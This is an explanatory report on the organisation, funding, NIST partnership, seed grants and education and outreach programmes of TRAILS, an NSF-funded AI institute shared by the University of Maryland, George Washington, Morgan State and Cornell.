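Virginia Byrne, who studies higher education at Morgan State, leads community projects on AI and education that cut across all four thrusts, though the university does not lead a thrust itself. Computer scientists Monireh Dabaghchian and Naja Mack joined her team at the start, along with student assistants. Morgan State was to receive nearly $1.25 million over five years, according to the university's *Morgan State Researchers to Collaborate in New NSF-Funded Institute*. That is about $250,000 a year, which does not pay for many people, and about 6% of the award, a small share for the university the team was counting on for community research. The gap in research money between Morgan State and Maryland is smaller than the figure suggests, because Maryland's share has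 to cover running the whole institute and Morgan State researchers have since won some of the institute's internal grants.

At Cornell, Valerie Reyna, a professor of human development, brought expertise in judgment and cognition to the study of how people interpret AI.

The universities also named Arthur AI, Checkstep, the DataedX Group, FinRegLab and Techstars as outside partners, but did not explain what each would do. Brandeis Marshall, the founder of DataedX, is listed on the institute's team, but the best-documented outside partner is Planet Word, a language museum in Washington that joined the list later.

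### Three universities or four

Some descriptions of TRAILS list three partner universities and others list four, depending on whether they include Cornell. On its home page, TRAILS calls itself a partnership of Maryland, George Washington and Morgan State, and mentions Cornell in a separate sentence with the outside organisations. The University of Maryland's copy of the award abstract names all four as partners.

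Geography probably explains much of this. The first three are in or near Washington and Baltimore, and Technical.ly reported on launch day that "three local universities" had joined Cornell, which is in Ithaca, New York. Cornell's part was also small. Maryland's announcement named only one Cornell researcher, Reyna, and the TRAILS *People* page now lists about 60 people on the main team, including two at Cornell and six at Morgan State.

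Counting four universities better reflects who does the research, because Cornell faculty lead projects and share in the institute's grants. TRAILS has moved toward that count, and in August 2026 it called itself a "four-university consortium" led jointly by Maryland and George Washington. George Washington had described itself as a co-leader since the launch. That claim is fair, because it leads two of the research thrusts and the deputy director is on its faculty, though NSF made the award to Maryland.

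### The managers NSF required

NSF required every winner to appoint a managing director or project manager other than the principal investigator, so that the professor leading the institute would not also have to run daily operations. Each institute also needed an external advisory board, but bidders could not approach possible members until they had won, so TRAILS could not have had a board ready at its launch.

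NSF had also required proposals to explain how the leaders would divide money among the partners, resolve conflicts, end projects that no longer fit the institute's goals and replace key people who left. The Maryland team's answers do not appear to be public.

Darren Cambridge, the managing director, builds connections among faculty and students at the four universities and works with outside groups from underrepresented communities, according to UMIACS's *Darren Cambridge*. He was in the post by autumn 2024, but it is unclear when he was appointed or whether anyone held the job before him. Broniatowski became deputy director, and the institute also employs a director of outreach and strategy and a program impact manager.

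TRAILS does not name an advisory board among its people, and no list of members seems to be public. The board may well exist, since NSF reviews each institute every year and would presumably notice if a required board were missing. Its membership matters more than it would at most institutes because TRAILS argues that people affected by a technology should help govern it. Putting community members on the board would be an obvious way to apply that argument to TRAILS itself.

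NSF required a planning retreat within 90 days, by the end of August 2023. The leaders held a planning meeting that summer, which may have been this retreat.

### NIST as a working partner

At the launch, the University of Maryland announced that NIST officials would work with TRAILS on "meaningful measures, benchmarks, test beds and certification methods", and listed eight qualities these might cover, from safety and fairness to accuracy and reliability. NSF had used almost the same phrase in its 2021 call and listed the same eight qualities in the same order. The announcement therefore shows that the university had accepted the funders' wishes, but not that the two sides had agreed on any particular project. TRAILS still uses the sentence in its research overview, which says in the future tense that NIST "will collaborate" with the institute.

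There is better evidence of contact from the institute's first year. On 16 and 17 October 2023, TRAILS helped to host a workshop at George Washington University on the part of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework that deals with measuring risk. According to TRAILS's *Operationalizing the Measure Function of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), the participants split into groups to work on four problems:

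- how to turn qualitative findings, such as those from interviews, into metrics that can be scored;
- how to design experiments that test an application together with its users;
- what a testbed for such experiments would need;
- how to document the results so that others can reuse them.

These are close to the tasks NIST had wanted help with, and the first is also a central problem for participatory AI. If residents tell researchers that a system feels disrespectful, an evaluator needs a way to compare ten systems on that complaint without losing what the residents meant.

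TRAILS ran the event with the Federation of American Scientists and a centre for AI safety at Northwestern University. NIST was not a host. Northwestern University's *Workshop to Explore Sociotechnical Standards to Better Manage AI Risks* (2023) said beforehand that the experts would gather "to create a testbed". Afterwards TRAILS described such events as helping NIST to develop a standard method for testing real systems on a large pool of people, which suggests that the testbed had not yet been created.

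The formal connection came in February 2024, when the University of Maryland joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a federal effort with more than 200 members. TRAILS and a Maryland laboratory that works for the Defense Department jointly lead the university's part in it. As part of joining, TRAILS signed a cooperative research and development agreement with NIST, which allows money, staff, equipment and intellectual property to move between the government and the university (University of Maryland, 2024). TRAILS faculty also sent NIST detailed responses to a request that followed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

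The agreement permits the exchange of staff but doesn't show that any staff moved, and TRAILS identifies nobody on its current team as a NIST employee. TRAILS also didn't report a finished benchmark or certification method in its news from the first year. It did continue to work with NIST, and the two later hosted the consortium's first plenary meeting together. The evidence supports a partnership in convening people and giving advice, which is useful to a standards agency but falls short of the "major role" in building measurement tools that NSF had described.

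### The seed grants

After the summer meeting, TRAILS put part of its money into seed grants, small awards for teams of its own researchers. In January 2024 it announced the first eight, worth just over $1.5 million in total. The University of Maryland said the grants were meant to bring a greater diversity of people into developing and governing AI.

The institute has since said the grants are meant to start new collaborations and produce early results that researchers can use to compete for larger sums elsewhere. This approach suits TRAILS because its people are spread over four universities and many disciplines, and a computer scientist and a lawyer who have never worked together are unlikely to win a large grant on their first attempt. The risk is that the institute becomes a collection of small projects instead of the coherent whole NSF wanted.

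| Round | Announced | Projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | January 2024 | 8 | Just over $1.5 million |
| Second | Autumn 2024 | 5 | $685,000 |
| Third | July 2025 | 7 | Just over $750,000 |
| Fourth | August 2026 | 5 | Just over $515,000 |

The grants have continued but become smaller, with the average falling from about $190,000 in the first round to a little over $100,000 in the fourth. TRAILS has awarded about $3.5 million to 25 projects, roughly a sixth of its $20 million in funding.

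One project in the second round of grants falls under the thrust on how people make sense of AI. According to Maryland Today's *New AI Seed Grants Support Trustworthy Tech*, Reyna and Broniatowski planned to study how people interpret false or misleading health advice from systems like ChatGPT, and to compare people's trust in health information from AI with their trust in the same kind of information from humans. The project also addresses overtrust, because a fluent but wrong answer about a medicine can do harm only if someone believes it.

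Another project, led by Peng Wei of George Washington and Furong Huang of Maryland, is mainly technical. Working with a Federal Highway Administration laboratory, they set out to develop safer driving algorithms for autonomous vehicles that could cope with many traffic conditions and kinds of driver. They expected the result to increase the trust of drivers and passengers, but the published summary describes no role for them in the design. The project could still produce a more trustworthy car, but by the conventional route of better engineering.

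In the third project, researchers from Morgan State and Maryland tried to adapt AI tools for teaching reading and mathematics to music, art and physical education, hoping to reduce disparities in schooling linked to race and where students live. This became the institute's main success story. Broniatowski said in 2025 that the work had led to a series of grants, ending with $4.5 million from the Gates and Walton foundations, which is more than TRAILS has spent on all four rounds of seed funding. (TRAILS reported it as a first-round project, but it belongs to the second.) However, the large grant is for mathematics teaching, one of the subjects the seed project was trying to move beyond. The seed money may have mattered more for building the team than for the idea it funded.

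Participation is easier to see in some projects from later rounds. In 2025 TRAILS funded a study in which young people, parents and educators help define what AI literacy means in their communities. In one 2026 project, students help design a certificate in the responsible use of AI in public health. In another, researchers will examine how local governments in Maryland and Washington involve the public in decisions about AI, and will then write guidance for other cities and counties, according to TRAILS.

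### Teaching and community work

In May 2023, Daumé wanted to rebuild undergraduate AI courses to include fairness and social impact in the basic material, then share the result worldwide. He told Castillo that his own course at Maryland still followed a Berkeley syllabus from 2007, and that he could give his students practice exams from 2010 because so little had changed. The team also planned an undergraduate research programme shared by the three local universities, graduate fellowships supervised across disciplines, boot camps to retrain workers, hackathons and summer programmes for high school students.

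By summer 2024 the youth programmes were furthest along. TRAILS's *Summer 2024 Education & Outreach Initiatives* lists a coding camp for middle schoolers at Morgan State, a two-week AI academy for high school students at Maryland and a four-week mathematical modelling workshop at George Washington. The workshop paid students up to $800 for travel and lunch.

More than 90 students from 12 states applied to the Maryland academy, and 26 completed it, according to the University of Maryland's *TRAILS AI Summer Academy Empowers Future AI Innovators*. They did 25 hours of online study, then worked on campus in groups. One group tried to find out which features drive a machine learning model's decisions, and another worked on teaching robots to predict how people move in crowds. The organisers aimed the academy at underrepresented communities but did not report how many of the 26 came from those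 communities.

Maryland had already run a camp similar to the academy in 2019, for 21 students, with AI4ALL, an organisation that promotes AI education. AI4ALL's *Powering the Future of AI with High School AI Summer Programs* describes that camp. The University of Maryland used both the AI4ALL and TRAILS names for the 2023 camp, so TRAILS probably took over a programme that already worked. That was a sensible way to have something running within weeks of the award, but the new institute deserves only part of the credit.

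Plans for older students had advanced less evenly. Undergraduates could spend ten weeks on research at Maryland with an $8,000 stipend. This was a start on the shared programme, though all the supervisors were at Maryland. George Washington ran a ten-week boot camp where graduate students learned to define interdisciplinary problems and explain their work to policymakers. The list of summer activities includes no worker retraining or hackathons. It would not normally cover changes to ordinary courses, but TRAILS's *News* does not report a rebuilt introductory course either.

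The institute's most concrete work with the wider public took place at Planet Word, where the Maryland researchers Marine Carpuat and Ge Gao taught visitors about AI and measured how much the visitors relied on imperfect machine translations. This fits the institute's aim of matching people's trust in AI to how trustworthy it is. However, the visitors were subjects in an experiment and did not help design a translation system.

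The institute's main meetings in its first year were for specialists. In December 2023 TRAILS and a data governance centre at George Washington University brought together experts from universities, companies and government to discuss the data used to train language models. One panel considered whether people who post their work online should have new protections against its reuse, according to TRAILS's *Addressing Gaps in Data Governance to Promote Trust in Generative AI* (2023). Researchers also held workshops and seminars on Capitol Hill, in keeping with the bid's promise to involve congressional staff.

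University news is a good source for appointments, grants and events, which are easy to check and which institutions like to publicise, but a poor one for judging whether participation has changed an AI system. For example, TRAILS reports that its researchers have been connecting BeFreeBot, a chatbot that helps people stop smoking, to the federal SmokeFree.gov website, and bringing a detector of AI-generated content to Wikipedia. Both could affect many people. But TRAILS's summary does not include what would be needed to credit participation, namely what smokers or Wikipedia editors had asked for, what the developers changed as a result and whether the tool then worked better.
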